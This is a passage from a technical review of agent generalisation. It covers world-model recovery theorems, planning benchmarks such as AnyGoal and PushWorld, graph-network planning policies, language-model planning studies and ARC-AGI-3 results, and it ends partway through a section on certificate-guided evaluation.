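They first prove that "general agents are not universal". If an agent falls short of the best possible success rate on one goal, the proof builds a longer goal that repeats the first one many times. An agent that succeeds 99% as often as the best agent on each repetition succeeds less than half as often when it must complete 69 repetitions, and less than 1% as often when it must complete 459. Whatever failure rate below 100% is allowed, the agent will exceed it on some goal.

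This proposition covers less than the phrase suggests. It allows unlimited goal depth, whereas Richens and colleagues fix a maximum depth, so the two results don't conflict. It also applies only to deterministic agents without memory, and a much simpler argument works for those. Suppose the robot must press "up" in the bottom left square and later press "down" in the same square. A robot with memory always succeeds, but one without memory presses the same button there every time, so its failure rate is already 1 at a depth of 2.

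For agents with memory, the proposition is false. An agent could be optimal on every goal except one, where it succeeds 99% as often as an optimal agent would. Its failure rate is then 0.01 at every depth. The repetition argument doesn't apply, because repeating the goal creates a different goal, on which the agent can act optimally. Such an agent would be hard to build, and mistakes often recur in practice, but these empirical observations don't prove that it can't exist.

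The main theorem doesn't depend on the proposition. It uses bets between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in m attempts. An optimal agent prefers r successes once p is at most (r + 1)/(m + 1), so its choices locate p on a scale with m + 1 divisions. If a deterministic agent has a failure rate of at most δ on these bets, with δ below 1/2, the error for that transition is at most

1/(2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ·p(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

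For p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, the newer bound is about 0.044, compared with 0.075 from the earlier theorem. More attempts shrink the first term but not the second, which stays at 0.031. Beyond about 240 attempts, the earlier bound is tighter. The newer bound is useful mainly for agents that are very reliable on goals of moderate depth.

The procedure certifies a transition by checking whether the agent's choices are consistent with the true value of p, so whoever runs it must already know that value. Lu and colleagues reply that a simulator, recorded data or targeted tests can often supply it, and that their aim is to audit the agent rather than discover the environment. The check also covers only the agent's first action, so it can confirm that the agent chooses the right bet but not that it would carry out the rest of the plan.

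In a random environment with 20 states, Lu and colleagues report an error bound of 0.67% at n = 100, compared with 5.31% for the earlier theorem. However, n appears to mean the number of attempts in the first figure and depth in the second, where a depth of 100 is about 50 attempts. With 100 attempts for both, the older bound would be about 3.7%, still more than five times as large.

A second experiment used a maze with 625 states. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door by a nearly optimal route when both were placed at certified transitions. It often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed certification. This is good evidence that the certificates identify where the agent's knowledge is reliable. But as in the 2025 experiments, the agent planned with an explicit model it had estimated from data, so the result doesn't extend to agents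 trained without one.

### New goals are not new environments

The theorems about goal depth concern an agent that is already competent in one environment, and they don't show that it could plan in another. Suppose the nine-square robot chooses perfectly on a floor with a slip rate of 0.1, then moves to a floor with a rate of 0.5 without being told that the rate has changed. If it has to bet on either at most eight successes in ten attempts or more than eight, it still chooses more than eight. That bet wins 74% of the time on the old floor but only about 1% of the time on the new one, where the other bet wins about 99% of the time. The robot's failure rate on this goal therefore rises from 0 to about 0.99.

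An observer who tested the robot on the new floor would recover the old floor's success rate of 0.9. Richens and colleagues cover this case with a variant of their theorem. If an agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is correct. Behaviour alone therefore can't show that the model is correct. Lu and colleagues make a similar point with a lower bound. If an agent does badly in the real environment, any model in which its behaviour would count as competent must be wrong about at least one transition. Their proof assumes that such a model exists.

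Richens and colleagues distinguish new goals from new environments, and argue that new environments require strictly more knowledge. Suppose a lamp and a light sensor in a building always come on at the same step. A transition model can predict this perfectly without specifying whether the lamp affects the sensor or the reverse. A robot with that model can plan for any goal in the original building. In a building where someone has taped over the sensor, the robot also needs to know that the lamp will still work.

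The 2024 theorems cover changed environments, but they also assume that the agent is competent in them. None of these results shows that training in a few environments leads to success in the rest of a family. An agent that succeeded across enough known changes would have to encode the causal structure of the environments, but the theorems don't explain how it could learn that structure from the environments it had visited.

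### Encoding a model without planning with it

An agent can encode a transition probability without using it to plan. Someone could work out the correct answers to the ten-attempt bets and store them in a table: "down" for k = 0 to 8, and "up" for k = 9 and 10. A robot that looked up its first action in this table, then kept returning to the bottom left square and pressing "up", would pass the test perfectly. An observer could read the success rate of 0.9 from the table. But the robot could not combine that number with others to find a route, or update it if the floor became more slippery.

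Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They state that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it, and that the theorem doesn't support deeper claims about what the agent knows. By "world model" they mean an approximation of the transition probabilities that can be recovered from the policy. By that definition, the table contains part of a world model.

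An observer who recovers enough of the transition model can use it to plan for goals the agent has never pursued, though errors in the recovered probabilities can make those plans worse. Richens and colleagues suggest using such models to check whether an agent's plans are safe.

An agent may have an accurate model of its environment but plan badly with it, in which case its poor choices would hide the model's accuracy. Richens and colleagues note that their procedure can therefore underestimate what an agent has learned, and that methods that examine the network directly may succeed where theirs fails. A network's internal activity determines its policy, so any information in the policy must also be present in that activity. To find out whether the network uses that information to plan, researchers have to change the internal representation and see whether the agent's actions change accordingly.

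## Experiments on planning with learned world models

Researchers can test a learned world model by connecting it to a planner and giving the planner a new goal. A model that has learned what actions do should still be useful if the physics has not changed. Many current models do badly on such tests, and more accurate predictions do not always lead to better plans.

### New goals with the same physics

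AnyGoal (Nam et al., October 2026) carefully controls what changes between training and testing. It has four simulated base tasks and eight variants with new goals. Each model trains only on expert demonstrations of a base task. Four variants only require the agent to move itself through free space, and the other four require it to push or grip an object.

Every variant has the same physics and keeps each factor within its training range, but combines the factors in unusual ways. For example, at least 95% of the block angles in a variant must be ones that were reasonably common in training. In the base task, Push-T, an expert far from the block is nearly always moving towards it, but in the variant Avoid-T, the agent has to move to a corner without touching the block.

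Five of the eight models receive camera images. Three of these predict a compressed description of the next image, and two generate the image itself. The other three models receive the true state from the simulator, such as positions and angles, so their failures can't come from errors in processing images.

All eight use the same planner. It draws 300 random sequences of 25 actions, predicts where each would lead, and keeps the 30 predicted to end closest to the goal. It then draws new sequences similar to those 30 and repeats this for 30 rounds. The agent carries out the resulting 25 actions and may replan once. The goal is a situation that the recorded agent reached 25 steps after the starting point, so a solution exists and each trial covers a short stretch of the task.

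The table shows success rates over three random seeds, averaged across the models in each group.

| Task | Type | What the agent does | True state | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | Base | Moves a dot through a gap to a target | 100% | 91% |
| TR-Route | Free space | Follows a bent route | 100% | 83% |
| Push-T | Base | Pushes a T-shaped block onto a mark | 91% | 58% |
| Avoid-T | Free space | Reaches a corner without touching the block | 100% | 25% |
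| Stack-T | Contact | Lays the block across the mark, facing the other way | 64% | 28% |
| Push-T Antigoal | Contact | Pushes the block away from the mark | 79% | 34% |
| Insert-Peg | Base | Puts a peg into a slot | 72% | 40% |
| Avoid-Peg | Free space | Moves an arm around the box without touching the peg | 87% | 49% |
| Extract-Peg | Contact | Pulls the peg out and puts it elsewhere | 20% | 14% |
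| Cube | Base | Picks up a cube and moves it | 25% | 41% |
| Cube-Hop | Free space | Moves and turns the gripper without moving the cube | 77% | 45% |
| Cube-Diagonal | Contact | Grips the cube by opposite edges | 16% | 35% |

### Free movement and contact

All three models with the true state did at least as well on every free-space variant as on its base task, and did worse on every contact variant. Nam and colleagues suggest that free-space tasks tolerate imperfect predictions because many routes lead to the goal. Moving an object to the right place leaves fewer options, since a small error can decide whether the gripper touches the object at all.

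Prediction errors often rose far more than success rates fell. Over five steps, the true-state models' errors were 70 to 476 times as large on Stack-T as on Push-T. On Cube-Diagonal, two of the models had errors about 940 and 1,030 times as large as on Cube, while the third model's error was 42% lower.

These ratios partly reflect how small the errors were on the base tasks. Multiplying them by the base errors gives mean squared errors of about 0.053, 0.046 and 0.030 on Cube-Diagonal, so the three models were similarly inaccurate there. The third model already had an error of 0.052 on the base task, roughly a thousand times the others', yet its success rate of 25% was between their rates of 30% and 21%. It is therefore hard to infer much about planning from an average error without knowing which predictions the planner relies on.

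Cube-Hop is also an exception to the simple pattern. It takes place in free space, but the first two models' errors were 14 and 30 times as large as on the base task over five steps, and 32 and 181 times as large over 25. Their success rates still roughly tripled, to 95% and 58%. Without a cube to move, the task was easy enough to solve with much less accurate predictions.

### What images add to the problem

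Image models fail more widely than true-state models. The difference is clearest on Avoid-T, where all three true-state models succeeded at least 99% of the time. Among the image models, success fell from 85% to 27% for LeWorldModel, from 74% to 11% for DINO-WM, from 43% to 0% for DriftWorld, and from 5% to 0% for IRASim.

One reason is that familiar factors can combine into an image the model has never seen. Its training images may include the agent in a corner and the block in the middle, but never both in the same image. The model then has to infer both positions correctly before it can predict what an action will do.

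The fifth image model, Sensorimotor World Model, kept its success rate of 85% on Avoid-T. It is also trained to infer the action taken between two successive images, which encourages it to represent whatever the agent can control. However, the benefit did not extend to contact. On Stack-T, the model succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 46% for LeWorldModel. The two models also receive different amounts of history, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra training task.

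On the TwoRoom variant, all five image models' prediction errors over 25 steps fell to between 1% and 94% of their base values. Two models still planned perfectly, but the success rates of the other three fell from 89% to 81%, from 90% to 73% and from 76% to 62%. Unfamiliar images can't explain these drops, because only the dot moves and the models had already seen it in every position it takes.

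Nam and colleagues suggest that the models' internal descriptions distort distances that matter for planning. The planner chooses actions by estimating how close each predicted outcome is to the goal, so it needs a good measure of closeness as well as good predictions. Two of the three affected models measure closeness by comparing pixels. If two small dots don't overlap, their images differ by about the same amount however far apart the dots are, which gives the planner little guidance.

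The true state can also give a poor measure. On the base Cube task, the true-state models succeeded 21% to 30% of the time, while two image models reached 60% and 73%. The true state includes variables that do not count towards success, such as the gripper's velocity. The planner may position the cube less accurately because it also has to match these variables.

*Before We Adapt* (2026) also finds that the form of the observations affects how models generalise. It trained two kinds of model in one room of a four-room grid and tested their predictions in the other rooms. When the observations gave position and direction, errors rose in the new rooms, especially for positions further outside the training range. Other representations generalised differently in the same rooms with the same models.

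### Predicting the expert instead of the action

A model trained only on expert records is especially likely to learn what the expert usually does next and ignore the action it is given, which can cause it to fail. The expert who always takes the correct door is an example of such training data.

To look for this problem, Nam and colleagues took states from the training data and replaced only the recorded action with others from a fixed set, such as a grid of nine directions. They then measured how much LeWorldModel's internal activity changed. A small change means the model is not very sensitive to the action.

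Sensitivity was lower where the expert's behaviour was most predictable. This happened where experts headed for the gap in TwoRoom and where they approached the block in Push-T. The other two base tasks showed similar patterns.

One would expect this if the model partly predicts the expert, but it is not proof, because the choice of action sometimes matters less. For example, a dot pressed against a wall stays there under several different actions, so even a perfect model would be insensitive to them. The test measures how much the model responds to actions but does not compare this with their true effect, which could be measured by running the same actions in the simulator. The test also covers only one model and does not show that low sensitivity causes the planning failures.

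An experiment that changed the training data provides stronger evidence. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a video world model on 200 simulated control tasks. To test whether the model's predictions depended on the actions, they shuffled actions between records and compared the prediction errors before and after. If the predictions don't depend on the actions, the ratio of the two errors is close to 1.

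They then continued training with a sampling rule that drew equally from each task instead of favouring tasks with long recordings, which raised the average ratio by 0.29. When they used the new rule only for the part of the model that compresses images, and kept the old rule for the part that predicts the effects of actions, the ratio rose by just 0.02, so extra training alone can't explain the improvement. The result supports the general claim that better data coverage makes a model use actions more. It does not test the narrower claim about experts, because the new rule changed only how often each task appeared.

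### What planning added in 2021

An earlier study, *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021), separated the benefit of learning a model from the benefit of planning with it. It used MuZero, which searches through possible futures with a learned model. This model predicts rewards, the values of future situations and the actions the search is likely to select, rather than images.

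The researchers trained agents on 500 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and tested them on new levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent that learned action values without a model scored 0.36. Training the agent to learn a model as well, without using it to plan, raised the score to 0.45. The full MuZero agent, which also plans with its model, scored 0.50. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the model rather than from planning with it.

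Extra training signals helped even more. When the agent also had to predict its own future internal states, its score rose to 0.64. The benefit depended on variety in the training data, and was almost zero with only ten training levels but substantial with 100 or more.

New tasks were harder than new levels. On Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, MuZero succeeded in 26.5% of attempts at unseen tasks after training on ten tasks, compared with 6.8% for the agent without a model. After training on 45 tasks, the rates were 17.7% and 10.8%. MuZero's success rate on the training tasks was 97.6% when it trained on ten tasks and 77.2% when it trained on 45.

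Anand and colleagues offered several explanations for the weak transfer. The training data came from attempts at the training tasks, so the model may have been inaccurate elsewhere. The model also learned mainly from rewards and values, so it may have left out features those tasks did not need. Finally, an agent with a new task still had to discover what earned a reward, whereas most of the theorems about planning for new goals assume that the agent is given its reward function.

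### New mazes and changed physics

Later studies obtained better results in unseen environments. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang et al., 2025) compared a planner that uses a learned model with five methods that learn policies directly. Each method trained on recorded movements in a few mazes and then had to reach goals in mazes with different walls. All six reached 100% success when the maze stayed the same. In new mazes, only the planner generalised well, and it did so even when trained on just five layouts.

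This was possible because the agent saw the whole maze from above and the training records came from random actions. The view from above contained everything that distinguished one maze from another. Because the actions were random, a model could not predict the next state just by learning an expert's habits.

Other methods beat the planner in some tests. In a simple two-room environment with plenty of good data, the planner succeeded 79.6% of the time, while the other methods succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time. When the training data included no passage through the door, the planner's success rate fell to 34.4%, while one of the other methods still reached 100%. Planning also made evaluation about 100 times slower.

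The same model worked for a new goal without further training. To make the agent avoid a pursuer, the researchers reversed the planner's objective from reducing distance to increasing it. The agent escaped more successfully than the only other method that could attempt the task.

When the physics of an environment changes, the agent may not be able to see what has changed. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a contextual world model called DALI. A separate network summarises whatever in recent observations and actions helps to predict the next observation, and the world model uses this summary. The policy trains on futures simulated by the world model, so the agent does not search through plans when it acts.

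In one task, the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. The researchers trained it with gravity between 4.9 and 14.7 m/s² and string lengths between 0.15 and 0.45. All the methods scored between 0.92 and 0.95 within those ranges. Outside them, with gravity as low as 0.98 or as high as 19.6 m/s², DALI scored 0.372 from direct measurements and 0.273 from images. The same kind of agent without the summary scored about 0.198 and 0.139.

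The gain from images is about 96%, but the agent still does poorly under extreme physics. In these tests, DALI did better than agents that received the true gravity and string length. Röder and colleagues suggest that those agents had adapted too closely to the values seen in training. On a walking task with images, however, an agent that received the true values scored 0.777 and DALI scored 0.758.

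The researchers also tested what the summary contained by changing one of its eight numbers. The simulated ball then swung on a shorter string and moved faster, as if gravity had also increased. This shows that the summary influences the model's predictions in a physically sensible way, but it also suggests that the model had not separated string length from gravity. The period of a small swing depends only on the ratio of the two, so a model can predict much of the motion from that ratio.

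### Robots that preview their actions

Zhang and colleagues' World Action Planner applies this approach to robot arms. A general-purpose model that processes images and text proposes a movement. A world model then generates a video of the likely result, and the first model checks it for problems, such as a collision with the rim of a basket. After correcting the movement, the system previews several slightly different versions and carries out the best one.

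The most informative comparison is with the same system without the previews:

| Test | With previews | Without previews | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two familiar tasks in a row | 72% | 42% | 20% |
| Familiar tasks in new layouts | 82% | 38% | 11% |
| New tasks in simulation | 78% | 40% | 18% |
| New tasks on a real robot | 65% | 10% | 5% |

The first three rows cover five, six and two tasks, with 50 trials per task. The last row covers two tasks, with 20 trials per task. With 26 successes in 40 trials, the true success rate on the real robot could plausibly be between about 48% and 79%. Even so, the advantage over the version without previews is probably too large to be due to chance.

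The new-layout test is close to zero-shot in the strict sense, because the world model and the robot's grasping policy trained only on the original layouts. The new-task tests are not, because the system first collected 50 exploratory trajectories in the simulated test environment, or ten failed attempts on the real robot, and trained its world model on them.

Hansen and Wang measured how much such practice can help. On ten unseen tasks, their video model achieved an average planning score of 0.276 without practice, compared with 0.118 for random actions. After training on 50 trajectories per task, collected where the model's predictions seemed least reliable, it scored 0.325. Training on either expert demonstrations or human play gave 0.362, and training on all the data combined gave 0.390. With only three test episodes per task, the smaller differences are uncertain.

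Training on records of random actions improved the model's predictions but reduced its planning score to 0.228, so more accurate predictions did not ensure better plans, as in the TwoRoom variant. Training on records in which the agent did nothing reduced the score to 0.163. Expert data worked well here because the test goals were the ones the experts had pursued, whereas AnyGoal changes the goals.

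### What the tests reveal about the theorems' assumptions

The theorem of Mutti and colleagues assumes that environments have similar dynamics and that training samples can be drawn from any state and action. AnyGoal meets only the first assumption. Its dynamics are identical in training and testing, so differences between environments add no error, but its training data come from experts instead of uniform sampling. The failures in AnyGoal therefore don't contradict the theorem. They show that identical dynamics are not enough for current models when the data leave out many combinations of states and actions.

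Comparing true states with images tests another common assumption, that the agent receives the relevant features directly. On Avoid-T, the average success rate fell from almost 100% with true states to 25% with images. A guarantee that assumes true features would leave out most of the difficulty that the image models face on this task.

Many theorems also assume that the planner finds the best plan for its model. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving an earlier planning method the simulator's true outcomes instead of predictions. With 16 candidate plans, it succeeded on 46% of the combined tasks and 50% of those with new layouts. World Action Planner reached 72% and 82% with an imperfect learned model and six candidates. A planner with a perfect model can therefore still fail if its search misses the good plans.

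The local-mechanism proposition requires training data to cover all the inputs that affect each part of the next state. In AnyGoal, Nam and colleagues checked the factors mostly one at a time, and then how often full combinations occurred, but they did not check the inputs to each mechanism. Cube-Diagonal probably violates the condition, because it involves a kind of grip that the experts did not use. A model could learn every mechanism correctly from the training data and still have no basis for predicting what that grip would do.

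No finite set of successes can prove that a system succeeds on every goal, though one reliable failure disproves it. If the eight variants were a random sample of possible goals, a model that passed all of them could still fail on up to 31% of goals, at 95% confidence. The researchers designed the variants by hand, so this limit does not apply.

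## Experiments on learned policies in unseen problems and environments

In classical planning, the agent receives the exact rules and true state of every problem, so its failures can't come from errors in a learned world model. This lets researchers test more directly whether a policy learned on small problems also works on large ones.

### Training on small problems, testing on larger ones

In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) trained a separate policy for each of ten planning domains. The experiments date from about 2023. Larger problems have more possible actions, so the policy scores each state the agent could reach next rather than having a fixed output for each action.

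The scores come from a graph neural network, which keeps a list of 64 numbers for each object. In each of 30 rounds, the network updates each object's numbers using information from objects that appear in the same fact, such as "block A is on block B". The same update rules work for any number of objects.

In Blocksworld, the policy was trained on problems with 4 to 7 blocks and tested on problems with 8 to 17. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between two rooms, it was trained with up to 9 balls and tested with up to 50. Policies from two versions of the training algorithm solved 87% and 88% of the 220 test problems across all ten domains. In these tests, the agent always took the highest-scoring step to a state it had not yet visited.

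Some of the successful plans were much longer than necessary. In Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, one version solved 77% of the problems. On the 15 of these that an optimal planner also solved, its plans took 23,839 steps in total, compared with 308 for the shortest plans. A policy that wanders this much may have solved some problems because of the rule against revisiting states.

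### What a graph network cannot express

A graph network of this kind can't represent some facts, however long it trains. Suppose one building has six rooms connected in a ring, and another has two separate rings of three rooms. A robot can reach all six rooms in the first building but only three in the second. If the description lists only rooms and doors, every room in both buildings has two neighbours, so all the rooms receive identical messages in every round and the network gives both buildings the same score.

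Ståhlberg and colleagues attributed part of the poor performance in Logistics to a similar limit. The network could not determine whether the vehicle carrying a package was in the package's destination city. When they included in the state description whether each package was in the right city, the success rate of the other version of the algorithm rose from 36% to 91%.

The remaining failures came from the training objective. Standard reinforcement learning trains a policy to find the shortest plan, which is NP-hard in Logistics. A compact policy probably can't do this for every problem, although a compact policy can solve every problem with somewhat longer plans. After the researchers changed the objective to reaching the goal without looping, the policy solved every test problem, with plans 11% longer than the shortest ones.

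The policies failed in two other domains for different reasons. In Reward, the agent collects items on a grid, and 30 rounds of messages can't carry information from an item more than 30 steps away. In Spanner, the agent has to pick up enough spanners as it moves along a corridor, or it reaches a dead end where it can't finish the job. The network can represent the rule for avoiding dead ends, but the policies failed when problems had more spanners or nuts than in training. They solved every test problem once the researchers calculated the values of training states exactly, which suggests that ordinary training had included too few dead ends.

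### Problems with hundreds of objects

Aichmüller and colleagues tested much larger increases in size. During training, their method searches for a solution to each problem, using a graph network's estimates to decide which actions to try first. The search results then improve the estimates, which makes the next search faster. A solution gives an upper limit on the number of steps to the goal, and a dead end receives a fixed penalty.

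For each of ten competition domains, the researchers used 70 problems for training, 30 for choosing the final network and 90 for testing. The table compares the learned policy, a search guided by the same network, and LAMA, an established planner that searches each problem from scratch. Sizes are numbers of objects, except where the table gives grid dimensions.

| Domain | Largest training problem | Largest test problem | Learned policy | Guided search | LAMA |
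|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 488 | 100% | 79% | 61% |
| Miconic (lift passengers) | 21 | 681 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Spanner | 28 | 833 | 100% | 27% | 33% |
| Ferry | 25 | 1,461 | 87% | 77% | 78% |
| Transport | 34 | 453 | 73% | 57% | 77% |
| Satellite | 27 | 596 | 61% | 33% | 100% |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 51 | 1,326 | 41% | 29% | 40% |
| Rovers | 28 | 596 | 24% | 11% | 79% |
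| Floortile (painting tiles) | 9 × 3 grid | 34 × 28 grid | 20% | 28% | 13% |
| Sokoban | 11 × 11 grid | 99 × 99 grid | 14% | 32% | 44% |

The policy solved an average of 62% of the test problems across the ten domains and LAMA solved 62.5%, but LAMA was far ahead on Rovers and Satellite. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute the weak results of all the learned methods in these two domains to the known limits of graph networks.

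Surprisingly, adding search often made the results worse. One reason is that the search could examine only 10,000 state-action pairs, while the hardest Childsnack problem has 46.7 million possible first actions. Another reason is that the network ranks actions within a state better than it compares different states. Suppose state A is 120 steps from the goal but the network estimates 80, while state B is 100 steps away and the network estimates 90. If the error is the same for every action in a state, the policy still picks the best action there, but a search that compares the two states would choose A, even though B is closer to the goal.

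To prove that the policy solves every Blocksworld problem, not only the 90 in the test, researchers would have to show that it always has a next step and never leads to a dead end or a loop. Researchers have proved this for some policies learned by symbolic methods, which express the policy in readable rules, but Aichmüller and colleagues say those methods do not scale well.

### Generated puzzles and worlds

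Agents can also train on large numbers of program-generated environments. In 2020, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels of some Procgen games before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In 2021, DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a system that generates simulated worlds and games to play in them. After about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, the agents earned at least some reward in nearly all of the new games the researchers had designed to test them. A successor in 2023 learned to improve over repeated attempts at an unfamiliar task.

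*Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) reduces the need for a simulator by training agents entirely inside a world model learned from recorded play. The method favours starting points from which the agent did better than it expected, because the agent has the most to learn from them. On new levels of seven Procgen games, the agents did significantly better than those trained with earlier methods that learn from recordings. Each imagined episode starts from a recorded state, so the recordings still limit the variety of levels the agent can practise on.

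Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that many agents that plan with a learned model pursue intermediate goals that the model generated but that no sequence of actions can reach. Training the agents to reject such goals substantially improved their performance.

PushWorld, a set of puzzles similar to Sokoban, can test a policy on both new puzzles of a familiar kind and new kinds of puzzle. Aichmüller and colleagues trained their network only on Level 0 puzzles, which a program generates. Level 1 puzzles are designed by hand and include larger and more varied shapes. The policy solved 93 of 200 new Level 0 puzzles, compared with 20 and 11 for two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The policy solved only 5 of 63 Level 1 puzzles.

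Using the same network to guide a search helped a great deal, and the agent solved all 200 Level 0 puzzles and 48 of the 63 on Level 1. LAMA solved 60 on Level 1 but examined about 30 times as many states. Knowledge too unreliable to act on directly can therefore still greatly reduce the search a planner has to do, if the planner has the exact rules and not too many actions to consider.

The method also depends on finding some solutions during training. On a 24-tile sliding puzzle, the search solved none of the training problems, so the network had no solutions to learn from and the agent failed all 1,000 test puzzles.

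### Plans inside a network trained without a world model

A network can form plans without being given a world model or a search procedure. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error. Simple classifiers could predict from its internal activity where the agent would later walk and which way it would push the boxes. When the researchers altered this activity to represent a different route, the agent usually took that route, which is evidence that it uses the plan rather than merely encoding it. The tests used new levels, some of them designed by hand, but the rules were always those of Sokoban. Guez and colleagues (2019) had shown that networks of this type can solve levels with more boxes than in training. Neither result shows that such a network could plan in a game with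 different rules.

### New problems and new rules

The planning policies described so far can't be used in a new domain. Their networks have a separate component for each type of relation, and none for relations that were absent in training. Aichmüller and colleagues had to leave out five Level 1 PushWorld puzzles for this reason. A language model doesn't have this restriction, because it can read the rules of a new domain as text.

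Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, tested whether a small language model can use a planning domain's rules to solve problems in that domain. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on solved problems from ten domains. For each new problem, the model read the rules, the starting state and the goal, then wrote a plan, which a program checked. Its plans were valid for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same ten domains, but for none of 500 problems from two unseen domains.

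Most of the failed plans were well formed, and relatively few included forbidden actions. Instead, the model looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. It seems to have learned how to read and apply rules, but not how to choose actions that serve an unfamiliar goal.

Changes that should make no difference to planning also affected the results in familiar domains. Replacing meaningful names with arbitrary symbols, in both training and testing, lowered the average score to 71.4%, and the score in one domain from 98% to 0%. A more compact way of writing plans lowered the average to 72.2%, and the Blocksworld score from 90% to 4%. Further training that rewarded any valid plan, rather than imitation of a particular one, brought the average back up to 78.1%. The success rate in unseen domains stayed at zero in every version.

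Belcamino and colleagues call this strong evidence of a gap in their setting, but they don't conclude that language models in general have it. They tested one small model, and ten training domains may be too few for it to learn planning as a general skill. Two test domains are also a small sample. Even if the researchers had picked them at random, two failures out of two would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that fails in only about 22% of domains.

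Larger models did far better in 2025. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that GPT-5 solved about as many problems as LAMA in domains from the same planning competition. GPT-5 and the two other models they tested did worse when arbitrary symbols replaced the names in these domains. The domains were already public, so they may have been in the models' training data. Testing models on unfamiliar rules requires environments that could not have been in that data.

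### Learning an unfamiliar game while playing it

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games designed to test agents in environments they have not seen, and some of the games are kept private. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of possible actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number people take on their first attempt (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). An agent scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as people do.

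When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.51%. By July, the best score was 7.78%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one common failure, a model correctly worked out what an action did nearby but built from it a false picture of how the whole game worked.

GPT-5.6's difficulty with the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was partly a memory problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its score tripled when the surrounding software kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. With these changes, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

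ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways of running the test. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the other, an adapter from the model's developer also preserves its hidden reasoning. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's best scores from that report and later results from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | With the developer's adapter |
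|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected GPT-6 Astra's score, which was 96.7% at the lowest reasoning setting and at least 98% at all the others. In the standard setup, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. These low scores were therefore due more to lost information than to an inability to work out the rules.

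At its highest reasoning setting, with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median includes only people who completed the level, so unfinished attempts do not inflate it.

Several of the strongest systems build an explicit world model as they play. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact notation of its own. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze game, extended the program to cover fights and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. The system built by Zeng and colleagues follows a fixed procedure in which a language model writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against everything seen so far and plans with it. Its score of about 99% on the public games includes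 reruns, because the researchers used a stronger model to retry games that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

Smaller open models can do this too. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), agents using a model that ran offline on a single graphics card scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The agents tested guesses about the rules with short runs of actions, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. They did not train on the test games. A year earlier, the best agent in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* had scored 12.58% on three private games.

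These results show how well an agent can learn within an episode. They can count as zero-shot under Kirk and colleagues' definition, but they don't meet the stricter standard of Mutti and colleagues, who require a good plan before the agent's first action. An agent would have to know the rules to meet that standard here.

The success of these agents is also consistent with the impossibility proofs, which rely on families of environments that hide the information the agent needs. ARC-AGI-3's designers, by contrast, tested the games on about 500 members of the public and kept them solvable by people. The games are also deterministic, so an agent that sees what a button does in some state knows what it will do there next time. In a random environment, the agent would need many attempts to learn how often an action fails. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and goals and don't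 represent the complexity of the real world.

### Measuring generalisation with certificates

A success count shows how many tasks an agent failed, but not where it went wrong in each one. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* proposes checking each step of an attempt. The tasks come in sequences that share the same deterministic dynamics, and the start or goal shifts by a fixed amount from one task to the next. For example, a car must drive round an obstacle to its goal, and in each new task it starts one unit further to the left.

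A certificate is a function that gives a number to every combination of a state and a task. It has to meet four conditions, the first three of which apply along a set of demonstrations:

1. The number is never negative in a safe state.
2. It falls by more than some fixed amount ε at each step until the car reaches the goal.
3. It is lower at the start of each task than at the end of the previous one.
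4. It is negative in every unsafe state, such as a collision.

If such a function exists, every demonstration reaches its goal safely. Suppose the function's value starts at 10 and falls by at least ε = 0.5 at each step. It can't fall below zero before the car reaches the goal, so the car must arrive within 20 steps, and it can't pass through an unsafe state on the way.

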